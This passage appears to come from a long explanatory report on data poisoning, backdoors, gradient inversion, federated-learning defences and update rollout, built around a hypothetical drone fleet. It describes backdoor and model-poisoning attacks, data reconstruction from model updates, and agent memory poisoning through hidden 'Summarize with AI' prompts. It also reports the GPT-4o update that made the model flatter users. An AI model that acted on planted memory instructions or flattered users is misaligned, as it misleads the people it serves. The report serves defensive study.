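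The starting weights matter because makers often train a new version from the previous one. If version 7 began with the weights of a poisoned version 6, removing the false records from version 7's list is not enough, and the engineers have to start again from version 5. They also need the history of each label. If an intruder relabelled a genuine picture, the engineers can restore the earlier label and keep the picture.

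A list of hashes is of little use if the records no longer exist. A maker that deletes ordinary frames after 90 days cannot rebuild last year's model. Keeping frames longer would help it recover but would also expose more data to theft, so it has to weigh the two.

Partition voting reduces the work of retraining. If the maker has 1,000 voting models and removes 100 inserted records, at most 100 models need retraining, which is about a tenth of the work of retraining them all.

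### What filters do to rare events

A fleet's records are valuable largely because they include situations that earlier versions never encountered, and those records look like outliers. Koh and colleagues give the example of a filter that discards the most unusual 5 percent of each class. In an archive of 100,000 pictures, it would remove 5,000. If 200 pictures show the first insulators coated in ice, the filter could remove many of them, and the next model would then learn little about ice. False records designed to look typical would stay in.

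The loss would come where the model is already weakest. Duddu and colleagues note that models struggle with categories that are rare in their training data and are easier to fool there. They also report that poisoning adds rare examples to the data, so a filter may fail to separate false records from honest rare ones. If the maker loosens the filter to keep the ice records, it may also keep more false ones.

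The maker could send unusual records to a technician instead of discarding them. Reviewing 5,000 pictures at half a minute each would take about 42 hours in every round of training. The technician would often have no second record to compare with the first, because only one drone may have flown in the ice, and the contribution cap may already have excluded most of its pictures. Sending another drone to the same pylon would settle many of these cases, but only if it arrives before the ice melts.

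## Training on the units without collecting raw records

A maker can also leave the records on the units. In federated learning, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A server combines the changes from many units into one model and sends it out for the next round. Google uses federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it to train speech recognition for Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

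### One round of training

Write w for the current weights and Δᵢ for the change that unit i makes to them. With m units in a round, the server usually computes

new w = w + (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ) / m

Suppose one weight is 0.50 and three drones train it to 0.53, 0.55 and 0.54. They send changes of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, and the new weight is 0.54.

When units train on their own records, the maker has no central store of raw records for a thief to copy or an intruder to relabel. But the model changes still travel to the server, where someone may read them, and a hijacked unit can send false ones. The raw records also stay on the units in readable form, because a unit cannot later train on a record it has encrypted with the collector's public key. A captor may therefore find more on a drone that does its own training than on one that encrypts each record for the collector.

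Labels are another difficulty. A keyboard learns the right answer when the user types the next word, but a drone that mistakes a nest for a cracked insulator needs a technician to correct it. It might be easier for each power company to train the drone's model on its own server, where its technicians add their corrections, and send the maker a single model update.

### What model changes reveal

In 2019 Zhu and colleagues showed that someone who sees a change to a model can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it. Researchers call this gradient inversion. The attacker starts with a random picture, computes the change it would cause, and adjusts the picture repeatedly until that change nearly matches the one the unit sent.

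In some networks, anyone who sees the changes from training on one record can calculate that record's inputs exactly. Training changes each weight of a first-layer neuron by some number c times the matching input, and changes the neuron's constant by c. If three weights change by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10 and the constant changes by 0.20, dividing the weight changes by 0.20 gives the inputs: 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5.

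Units normally train on a batch of records, so most neurons mix several records. But a ReLU neuron ignores any record that gives it a negative sum, so a few neurons may respond to only one record in the batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover those records first. They compute what each recovered record contributed to the other neurons and subtract it, which leaves some of those neurons with only one unknown record. They repeat this until no such neuron remains.

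The table gives the share of records that a server recovered when it followed the rules and only read what it received.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Phone motion-sensor readings | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's conclusion reports recovery of 94 to 100 percent at batch sizes up to 128, but only two of the eight data sets reached that level at 128. The attack needs a first layer in which every neuron receives every input, and a unit that takes a single training step before replying. The researchers tested it on a two-layer network with random weights, as at the start of training. Unusual records were the easiest to recover, which is a problem for a fleet whose most valuable records are of rare events.

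Modern vision models seem much harder to attack. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried the match-and-adjust method on standard image classifiers and object detectors. Each batch held one picture, and the attacker was given its correct label. The attack recovered a picture with recognisable structure from only one of five current ImageNet models, and produced patches of colour or noise from the others. Three object detectors, the type of model a survey drone might use, also resisted the attack under their normal training settings. In one standard network, changing only the order of a few operations decided whether the attack worked.

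Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software and so benefits from a reassuring result. However, the team strengthened the attack before reporting that it failed. They exclude attackers who have a generative model of similar pictures and make no claim about other kinds of data. Their findings are compatible with those of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi because the two teams attacked different networks. The drone's camera model is probably fairly safe from a server that only reads, but a simple model of battery and temperature readings may not be.

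Other attacks relax some of these limits. *SPEAR++* (2025) reports exact recovery even when units take several training steps or add some noise, though Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 records for a network as wide as theirs. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that combine changes from several rounds or recover text from language models.

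A server that tampers with the model before sending it out can recover more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98 percent of a batch of 300 ImageNet pictures this way, and *ARES* (2026) claims to handle large batches without altering the network's design. Units can defend themselves by checking the model's weights for statistical anomalies before they train. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes such a check and concludes that tampering servers are no serious threat in practice. That conclusion holds only if units run the check and attackers don't find a way around it.

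Uncertainty about these attacks has affected at least one project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patients' data, and the project was not extended. They add that the regulator has since become more favourable to the technique.

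### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues designed for federated learning in 2017, lets the server compute the total of the units' changes without access to any individual change. Each pair of units agrees on a secret random number. One unit adds it to its change and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

The three drones have changes of 3, 5 and 4. Drones 1 and 2 agree on the number 40, drones 1 and 3 on 25, and drones 2 and 3 on 70. They keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, so a masked number could be anything from 0 to 99.

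| Drone | Change | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 40 + 25 | 68 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 − 40 + 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 25 − 70 = −91 | 9 |

The server adds 68, 35 and 9 to get 112, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 100. This is the total of 3, 5 and 4, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. A real system does the same for every weight, with a much larger number than 100.

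If drone 3 loses its connection before replying, its masks no longer cancel, so the protocol lets the remaining drones help the server reconstruct them. Secure aggregation also needs enough honest participants. If drones 1 and 2 work with the server, they can subtract their own changes from the total and learn drone 3's.

Adding changes together makes gradient inversion harder too. If 50 drones each take one training step on 20 records, the total contains the same information as one step on a batch of 1,000. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests, a server that only read its messages recovered at most 4 percent of a batch of 1,024, but one that tampered with the model recovered nearly half of a batch of small photographs. The total can still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, so developers typically also add differential privacy.

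### Checking a contribution that the server cannot see

Masks that hide a drone's change also hide whether that change is poisoned. A hijacked unit can train on false records, and it can also send arbitrary numbers, which researchers call model poisoning.

In 2020, Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated an attack that puts a backdoor in the shared model. The attacker trains a model with the backdoor and multiplies the resulting change before sending it to the server. If the server averages 30 changes, multiplying by 30 cancels the division, and the backdoor enters the shared model at nearly full strength. In *RoFL* (2021), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues reproduced the attack with a single malicious participant in a single round. In one test, the shared model learned to classify green cars as birds.

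A limit on the size of each change stopped these one-round attacks. Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting it at 1.5 times the median size that participants report, since a few false reports cannot move a median far. With secure aggregation, however, the server cannot measure an individual change to see whether it exceeds the limit.

The RoFL system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a unit prove a fact about a hidden number without revealing the number. The unit first sends a commitment, which hides the number and prevents the unit from changing it later. It then proves that the number lies within the permitted range. The server discards a contribution if its proof fails.

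To limit the overall size, RoFL requires the unit to prove that the squares of its numbers add up to less than a set amount. Because the arithmetic keeps only remainders, a large total can count as a small one. With remainders after division by 100, for example, a change of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0. RoFL therefore also requires proof that each number is small.

The proofs take a lot of computation, so RoFL can check a random selection of weights when the limit applies to each weight separately. The server chooses the selection after receiving the commitments, when the unit can no longer alter them. If 0.5 percent of 262,000 weights exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 weights leaves a one in 100 million chance of missing every violation. An attack that altered only a handful of weights could go undetected, but Lycklama and colleagues expect it to be very hard to design.

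The next table compares the time per round for 48 participants using secure aggregation alone and with these random checks.

| Model | Weights | Without proofs | With proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 62,000 | 2 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Larger image classifier | 273,000 | 21 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Text generator | 818,000 | 881 seconds | 1,114 seconds |

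The protection adds relatively little time to the text generator's training because that training already takes so long. Random checks save time but barely reduce the amount of data sent. For 262,000 weights, each participant sends 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as the unprotected change.

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the units check one another. Each unit splits its change and its proof into shares and gives one to every other unit. A small group of units learns nothing from its shares, but together the units can verify the proof and remove a bad contribution without stopping the round. EIFFeL can enforce rules other than a size limit. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as an unpoisoned one, taking 2.4 seconds per round.

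One such rule checks the direction of a change, since even a small change can push the model the wrong way. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has each unit prove that its model is close to a reference model and points in a similar direction. The server trains the reference model on its own clean data. A rule like this might also reject the change from an honest drone that is the only one to have seen ice, because that change would differ from the others.

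Proofs of this kind do not show that a unit trained on genuine records, because a drone that trains correctly on data from a staged scene passes every check.

### Limiting one unit's influence with noise

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one participant can affect the result. For any outcome of training, it requires that

P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

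where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The server usually achieves this by capping the size of each unit's change and adding random noise to the total.

The limit applies to poisoning as well as to privacy. Suppose a model trained without the attacker's unit would show a certain harmful behaviour 1 percent of the time. Ignoring δ, with an ε of 0.1 the unit can raise this to at most 1.1 percent, and ten hijacked units can raise it to at most 2.7 percent. With an ε of 5, the formula allows any probability, so it guarantees no protection against even one hijacked unit.

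Noise makes the model less accurate, especially in small fleets. The noise must hide one unit's capped change however many units there are, so after averaging it is 100 times smaller with 3,000 units than with 30. If the units do not trust the server and each adds enough noise to hide its own change, the total noise for 3,000 units is about 55 times larger than if a trusted server added it. Lycklama and colleagues consider this impractical in many situations. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each unit can add just a small share of the noise.

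Much of the lost accuracy is on rare events. If only one drone has flown in icy conditions, a strong guarantee prevents the model from learning much from that drone's records, whether they contain useful information about ice or a backdoor.

### How many units an attacker needs

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat of poisoning. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to a quarter of the participants. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean up to 250 million phones.

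They also tested more modest attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. On a handwriting task, falsifying the data of 0.1 percent of participants reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 percent. Falsifying the model changes from 0.01 percent of participants reduced it to 73.4 percent. Both results are for plain averaging, which the researchers call highly robust, although a loss of ten percentage points seems substantial. With simple defences such as a limit on the size of changes, attackers who controlled 1 percent of participants usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

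Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard. Their percentages are less reassuring for a small fleet, because one hijacked drone is already 0.1 percent of a fleet of 1,000, while 0.01 percent of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones.

The study also leaves out backdoors, which were Bagdasaryan's concern. Lycklama and colleagues found that a size limit defeats backdoors in common inputs but not in rare ones. One attacker who took part in every round taught a digit classifier to read European-style sevens as ones, reaching 50 percent success after 75 rounds. A similar attack on unusual aircraft pictures took 500 rounds. Common pictures with an artificial pattern added behaved like rare ones, because honest records do little to counteract such a trigger.

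An attacker would rarely get into every round of a large system. If the server picks 50 of 1,000 drones at random each time, one hijacked drone takes part in about one round in 20, so it would need some 1,500 rounds to appear 75 times. An attacker with 20 hijacked drones would average one per round. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, treats one attacker with several units as an especially serious threat. In a fleet small enough for every unit to take part each time, even a single captured drone is in every round. A size limit is therefore useful, but it cannot be a small military fleet's only defence.

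### Where the method suits a fleet

Federated learning works best when records are too sensitive to share and the units have spare computing power. Hospitals and competing power companies are good candidates. A drone may also have enough computing power, at least while it is charging. Training on a picture takes roughly three times as much calculation as classifying it, so a drone that classifies ten frames a second could train once on 5,000 frames in about 25 minutes, if it has enough memory.

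Whether the method saves bandwidth depends on what the units would otherwise send. A vision model with 3 million weights takes up about 12 megabytes, so a drone that takes part in 100 rounds uploads 1.2 gigabytes and downloads the same amount. If each frame is 2 megabytes, this is far less than the 10 gigabytes needed to send all 5,000 frames, but more than the 200 megabytes needed to send a selection of 100. With proofs as large as RoFL's, the upload would grow to about 58 gigabytes.

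Militaries are interested in training on the units largely because they want to send less data. *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality*, an undated article by Munoz for the defence publisher Janes, quotes Justin Neroda of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who expects training on fielded systems to become more common. Neroda says that it hardly exists in current systems, and that the difficulty is combining what the systems learn "without sending all the data back".

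But testers often need that data. If the maker receives only model changes, it cannot look at the picture of the nest, add it to the collection of hard cases or show it to an accident investigator. IDA's proposal to judge risky abilities from logged decisions also requires someone to read the logs. A maker could train on the units and still collect full records of only the accidents and corrected mistakes, leaving a much smaller archive to protect.

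Secure aggregation also makes it harder to recover from poisoning. When a maker with a central archive discovers a hijacked drone, it can remove that drone's records and retrain. With secure aggregation, the maker has only totals, so it cannot subtract one drone's contribution. It has to restore the model from before the drone's first suspect round and repeat every later round with the other drones, which is possible only if they still have their records.

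## Why model updates are batched, and what batching costs

Drones that train on their own records don't have to send anything back. With continuous learning, each one could put what it learns into service by its next flight instead of waiting months for an update. In the IDA report, Porter and colleagues recommend that the Department of Defense not pursue continuous learning "at this time".

### IDA's case against continuous learning

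Porter and colleagues consider the name misleading because a system that keeps changing itself may get better, get worse or stay much the same, and only testing can show which. Since the changes never stop, testers would have to keep confirming that each one helped and repeat the regression tests every time.

They also argue that one unit collects too little experience to learn much. OpenAI's 2018 video-game bots needed 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a standard that takes a person about 10,000 hours. Simulations can run faster than real time, but drones over power lines can't, so a thousand drones that pooled their records would need ten years of round-the-clock flying to collect as much experience.

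This argument holds up less well today than the one about testing. The bots started from nothing, whereas a drone only has to adjust a trained model. The poisoning experiments show that an adjustment can take very few examples. Sanderson and colleagues created a backdoor by altering 90 examples. A single drone could therefore collect enough records to change its behaviour long before it had made enough flights to show that the change was an improvement.

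If each drone updated its own model, even a real improvement would stay on the drone that made it. When one drone learned to recognise nests, the other 999 would go on reporting them as cracked insulators, and the fleet would gradually acquire the "idiosyncratic capabilities and weaknesses" that Porter and colleagues warn about. They would instead record the new experience, check it and include it in periodic retraining, so that every drone gets the improvement after people have reviewed and tested it.

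Testers do not decide which systems a military builds, so the report also describes a fallback, modelled on how armed forces recertify people. Each unit would regularly run simple checks on its own critical behaviours. Less often, an expert at battalion level, probably a contractor's field representative, would run more detailed ones. Occasionally, a formally tested upgrade would make all the units consistent again. The simple checks would catch only gross failures, since a drone that has begun to fail one time in 100 will still pass 20 checks in a row about 82 percent of the time.

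The Department of Defense is more open to the idea in its 2025 guidebook, which calls it "dynamic learning". The guidebook also states that test results describe a changing system at only one point in time. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might include good ground. It also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is greater when everyday work leaves out rare but important situations, so a drone that flies all summer might lose its ability to recognize ice.

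But the guidebook also lists a risk in not using dynamic learning, because an enemy may be able to exploit a system that could have adapted and didn't. It adds that overly burdensome tests could delay useful systems. IDA advised against continuous learning in 2020, and five years later the department treated it as something testers may have to manage.

### How many trials one version needs

Suppose testers want to show that a version of the drone's model fails on fewer than 1 percent of flights. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5 percent at 299 flights:

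0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A run of 299 flights without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If all 1,000 drones run the same version, those 299 flights cover the whole fleet. If each drone has learned differently, each needs its own 299 flights, or 299,000 in total. At ten minutes a flight, testing the shared version takes about 50 hours, while testing the separate versions takes 5.7 years of continuous flying, by which time the drones would have changed again.

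The test also rejects many good versions. A drone that fails on only 0.1 percent of flights has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 flights, so testers would have to investigate about 260 of every 1,000 such drones.

They could save time by picking 299 drones at random and flying each one once. If none failed, that would be evidence that the fleet's average failure rate is low, but it would reveal little about any particular drone. If three of the 1,000 drones had learned something on their own that made them fail every time, the sample would miss all three about a third of the time.

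The figure of 299 assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Flying past the same pylon 299 times in the same light is closer to one trial than to 299, and daytime flights don't test performance at night. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could run into the billions or trillions.

Testing also assumes that the model stays the same from the first flight to the last, which isn't true if the drone learns continuously. Testers could freeze the model during the trials, but the results would apply only until the drone started learning again.

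The total of 299,000 is a worst case. Drones that started from the same weights probably still behave alike in most situations, so a trial of one is some evidence about the others. To rely on that evidence, testers would need to know how far each drone had drifted, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that from the weights of a large network.

### Ten failures either way

Sharing one version also has a drawback, because a serious fault in it affects every drone. Suppose each version, however carefully tested, has a 1 percent chance of containing such a fault. If 1,000 drones each run a separate version, the expected number of faulty drones is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If they all share one version, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are faulty.

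| | 1,000 separate versions | One shared version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty drones | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is faulty | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 are faulty | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all are faulty | Practically zero | 1% |

Whether a shared version or separate versions are worse depends on the consequences of a failure. A power company with spare drones can cover for ten broken ones but not for 1,000. An air force that lost every aircraft of one type on the same morning might lose a war. But if a single failure could kill someone, separate versions are worse because they make at least one failure almost certain.

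The comparison also slightly favors the separate versions, because it assumes that each version gets the same amount of testing. Testers who could run 299,000 flights across the separate versions could instead run them all on the shared one. If it never failed, they could claim a failure rate below about 0.001 percent.

Separate versions of a model could still fail together, because they would all inherit any fault, including a backdoor, in the model they started from.

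### When five of the drones are hostile

Suppose an attacker controls five of the 1,000 drones. If each drone learns only from its own records, the attacker's false records affect only those five, which the attacker could already misuse.

If the maker pools the records and every drone contributes equally, the attacker supplies 0.5 percent of them. Pooling dilutes an attempt to make the model worse in general, but it doesn't dilute a backdoor. With a cap of 100 frames per drone, the attacker can place 500 frames. That may be enough for a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to put a simple one in a language model. If the attack works, the next release delivers the backdoor to all 1,000 drones.

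Let q be the chance that the false records survive screening and testing and have their intended effect. Pooling then compromises 1,000q drones on average, compared with five under local learning. These are equal when q is 0.5 percent, so pooling compromises more drones on average unless the maker's defences stop at least 199 out of 200 attacks.

Local learning loses this advantage if the attacker stages a scene that many drones pass. If 400 drones film the same misleading ribbons and learn from the pictures, the attacker has poisoned 400 models without controlling any drone. Each drone also has only its own honest records to counteract the false ones. With pooling, a reviewer might notice that the same ribbon appears in records from across one district.

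### Two updates that reached everyone

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. The file made CrowdStrike's software read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand.

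The file contained no AI model, but a model update could spread the same way. A bug in CrowdStrike's own checking program had let the file pass. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the main software but not on configuration files, so computers crashed even for customers who stayed behind. The drone's maker could make the same mistake if it released new weights gradually but sent a new score threshold to every drone at once.

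In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. This failure was harder to detect because nothing crashed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Batching creates this risk because a batch can combine changes that nobody has tested together.

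OpenAI tested the combined model and got good results on its standard evaluations. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It rolled out the model over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

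User ratings therefore contributed to the fault and also made it harder to detect, because people who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly in both training and trials. No attacker was involved, but someone who could falsify many ratings might get a bad version approved in the same way. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

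### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the maker gives a new version to a few units, watches them and then extends it to more. The drone's maker might begin with ten drones, go on to 100 and finish with all 1,000. Suppose the new version has a fault that appears on 1 percent of flights. If each of the first ten drones makes 30 flights, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

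1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and only ten drones have it. If the fault appears on one flight in 10,000, the same trial has a 3 percent chance of revealing it, and the maker would need about 30,000 flights to reach 95 percent. With 100 drones in the second stage, that would be 300 flights each.

The first ten drones should also work in different places, because a trial held only in a desert won't reveal faults caused by ice. Finding some faults takes time as well as a large number of drones. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the model changes over time. A trial of a few days could easily miss such a problem. Staging also offers little protection against a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker can wait until every drone has the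 new version before triggering it.

Automatic rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use. The drone keeps the previous version in a separate part of its memory and runs the new one provisionally. If the new version crashes, fails a self-test or cannot contact the maker within a set time, the drone restarts with the old one. This requires no outside instructions, so the drone can restore the old version even when the fault prevents it from receiving any.

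The maker can also apply a rule to the whole first group. If the old version made 20 errors per 1,000 flights, the maker might withdraw a new version that makes more than 35. A version as good as the old one would exceed that limit by chance less than once in 1,000 releases, while a version with a true rate of 50 errors would exceed it more than 98 percent of the time. The rule works only if the program can count the errors. A crash is easy to count, but a nest reported as a cracked insulator looks like any other report until a technician checks it. The rule would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the measurements OpenAI was using had improved.

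To stop forged error reports from triggering a rollback to a weaker version, the maker can let drones return only to the last approved version and have a person confirm any fleet-wide withdrawal.

A maker that wants lasting protection can keep two versions in service, each on half the fleet. If each version has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious fault, the chance that the whole fleet is faulty falls to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least half of it is faulty rises to almost 2 percent. The expected number of faulty drones is still ten. The maker also has to pay for 598 trials instead of 299 and maintain both versions, and half the fleet may lack the latest improvements.

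The two versions must also differ enough to fail separately. Versions 6 and 7 would usually share most of their training records, so a false record that entered the archive before either was trained would affect both. Training them on records from different customers would give better protection, though each would then learn from half the data.

### What waiting costs

A batched fleet goes on making a known mistake until the next release. If the maker starts a new batch every T days and takes L days to train, test and deliver it, a drone that meets something new on a random day will wait on average

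T/2 + L

for an update that includes it. With monthly batches and six months of work on each, the wait is about 195 days. If the work takes six days, the wait is 21.

The US Navy has made roughly this improvement for the underwater drones that search for mines. Their models interpret sonar readings of the seabed, which differs from place to place. Retraining and updating the models could take up to six months, according to Latent AI, one of the contractors. The Navy showed a faster method at an exercise in autumn 2023, and Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that it cut the time from six months to a few days, a 97 percent reduction.

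Domino's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* gives a different breakdown. Domino, which supplies software for the project, says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and delivery to the vehicles from six months to six days. The two accounts may measure different parts of the work, and Domino has an interest in impressive figures. Both describe a large improvement, but neither gives how much of the remaining time is spent on testing, so readers can't tell whether a six-day update includes three days of trials or three hours.

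The Navy evidently values the speed. In April 2025 it continued the project with a $16.5 million award and extended it beyond mines (Axios, *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*, 2025). A later deal is for finding mines in the Strait of Hormuz, where crews risk attack for as long as the search lasts (Tom's Hardware, *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*). An official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office behind the project, told gCaptain that the technology had halved the time it takes to search the ocean floor.

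Porter and colleagues would make this kind of speed part of a system's evaluation. Testers would give each developer the same limited data, time and money, then measure how well the system performed a new task and whether it had lost any old skills. The limits matter because a developer can make a system seem to learn quickly by using more data, time or money than would be available in a real war.

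Software companies can update far more often than navies. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It released new versions throughout the day and trained on whether users accepted or rejected the suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. This is still batching, because Cursor trains the model centrally and gives each version to many users.

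Such a short cycle suits a product whose users see each suggestion and can easily reject a bad one. It also lets false feedback reach the model quickly, leaving little time for anyone to notice. More frequent releases would be expensive for the drones, because monthly updates need 12 × 299 = 3,588 test flights a year and weekly ones need 15,548. Each extra release is also another chance for a bad version to pass, since a version with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent passes the test about one time in 20.

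A central process won't help much when conditions change within hours, as when an enemy switches to a new jamming frequency during a flight or smoke drifts across a camera. The case for letting the drone adapt on its own is strong here, but it doesn't need to change all its weights. The maker could let it adjust one setting, such as its correction for haze, within a fixed range. Testing five values would take 5 × 299 = 1,495 flights, and would be enough to cover the range if the values in between behave no worse. If the drone also returned to its normal setting after each flight, a misleading scene could not affect the setting on later flights.

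When the maker knows in advance how places differ, it can train a separate model for each. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by Latent AI, pointed out that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. Two models, each tested in its own waters, would need 598 trials in total, and all the vehicles in the same waters would still behave alike.

### How the FDA treats global and local changes

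Makers of medical devices face the same choice, because a model that works well in one hospital may need adjusting for another hospital's scanners or patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for such changes in advance. Under the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

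The plan must state whether each change is global (the same on every device) or local (for example, to suit one hospital or patient), and whether software makes the change automatically or a person takes part. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | A person takes part | Software makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Engineers retrain the model and send it to every hospital | Software retrains the shared model and releases it if it passes preset tests |
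| Local | An engineer adjusts the model for one hospital's scanner | A monitor adapts to one patient while in use |

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA applies the term "continuous learning" to all automatic changes, including global ones. It is willing to consider these changes but notes that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what the software may change. For local changes, it says manufacturers should explain which local conditions justify a difference. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August 2025 version, which still covers automatic, manual, global and local changes.

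In the earlier text, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, which guards against gradual decline. Suppose a manufacturer accepts any update that loses no more than 0.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the previous version. Ten updates that each lose 0.4 points would all pass, leaving the device four points less accurate. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the original would stop the second update, because the total loss would be 0.8 points. This comparison would also help a fleet if an attacker were adding a few false records to every batch.

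The FDA also suggests questions for manufacturers to answer in their plans, including how they will prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect the model's performance. Other questions are whether a faulty update can be reversed, how monitoring will detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and whether users can decline an update. Local changes make the monitoring harder because a device adapted to one hospital produces few results for comparison. Letting users decline updates protects them from a bad release but leaves several versions in use at once.

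### Why units with the same weights can still differ

Batching reduces the differences between units but doesn't remove them. One drone may have a scratched lens or a camera from a different factory, so its model receives slightly different pictures of the same pylon. If some drones have an older chip, the maker may have to compress the model to fit. The compressed model can give different answers in close cases, so testers should treat it as a separate version.

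Drones also miss updates while they are in storage or out of range. If each release has a 95 percent chance of reaching any given drone, about 950 of the 1,000 will have the latest version, 47 the one before it, and two or three something older. Some drones may therefore still be flying with a weakness that the maker fixed months ago.

Some differences in how a model behaves are deliberate. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) noted that a single default behaviour could not satisfy ChatGPT's 500 million users. Companies therefore let people choose a tone or write standing instructions, so the same model behaves differently for different users.

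AI agents increasingly also have a persistent memory, which brings back much of what batching was meant to prevent. The agent saves notes about past tasks and adds the relevant ones to its input when a new task begins. If m stands for those notes, its output is

y = f(x, m; w)

The weights w stay fixed, but the output can change when the memory m does. Suppose two maintenance agents with the same weights schedule repairs for the power company, and one has saved the note "reports from the northern line are usually false alarms". That agent may postpone a repair there that the other would order immediately. Testing both agents with empty memories would show no difference between them.

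OpenAI reported that, in some cases, users' saved memories worsened the flattery caused by a faulty GPT-4o update, although it had no evidence that they did so generally. A new version may also interpret old notes differently from the version that wrote them, so a regression test should include agents with months of notes as well as new agents.

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without touching the training data. In 2025 Dong and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could plant misleading records in an agent's memory by sending it carefully written queries. If the agent shared that memory among its users, it could later retrieve those records while working for someone else. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying something similar for advertising, by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opened an AI assistant with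 a request to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but that count doesn't measure how often they succeed.

A false note in an agent's own memory affects one user, much as local learning confines the damage to one drone. If agents share a memory, the note can affect all of them within minutes, without the training, testing and staged release that new weights would go through. The maker could review new notes in batches before adding them to the shared memory, but the agents, like the drones, would then have to wait to learn from them.

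Wiping every agent's memory at each release would restore uniformity more thoroughly, but it would also erase the preferences and past work that users wanted the agents to remember. The maker could instead record where each note came from and when, so that it can remove the notes from a bad source and keep the rest. Investigators also need this history, because they cannot reproduce an agent's decision without the notes it had at the time.

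## What official guidance and law require

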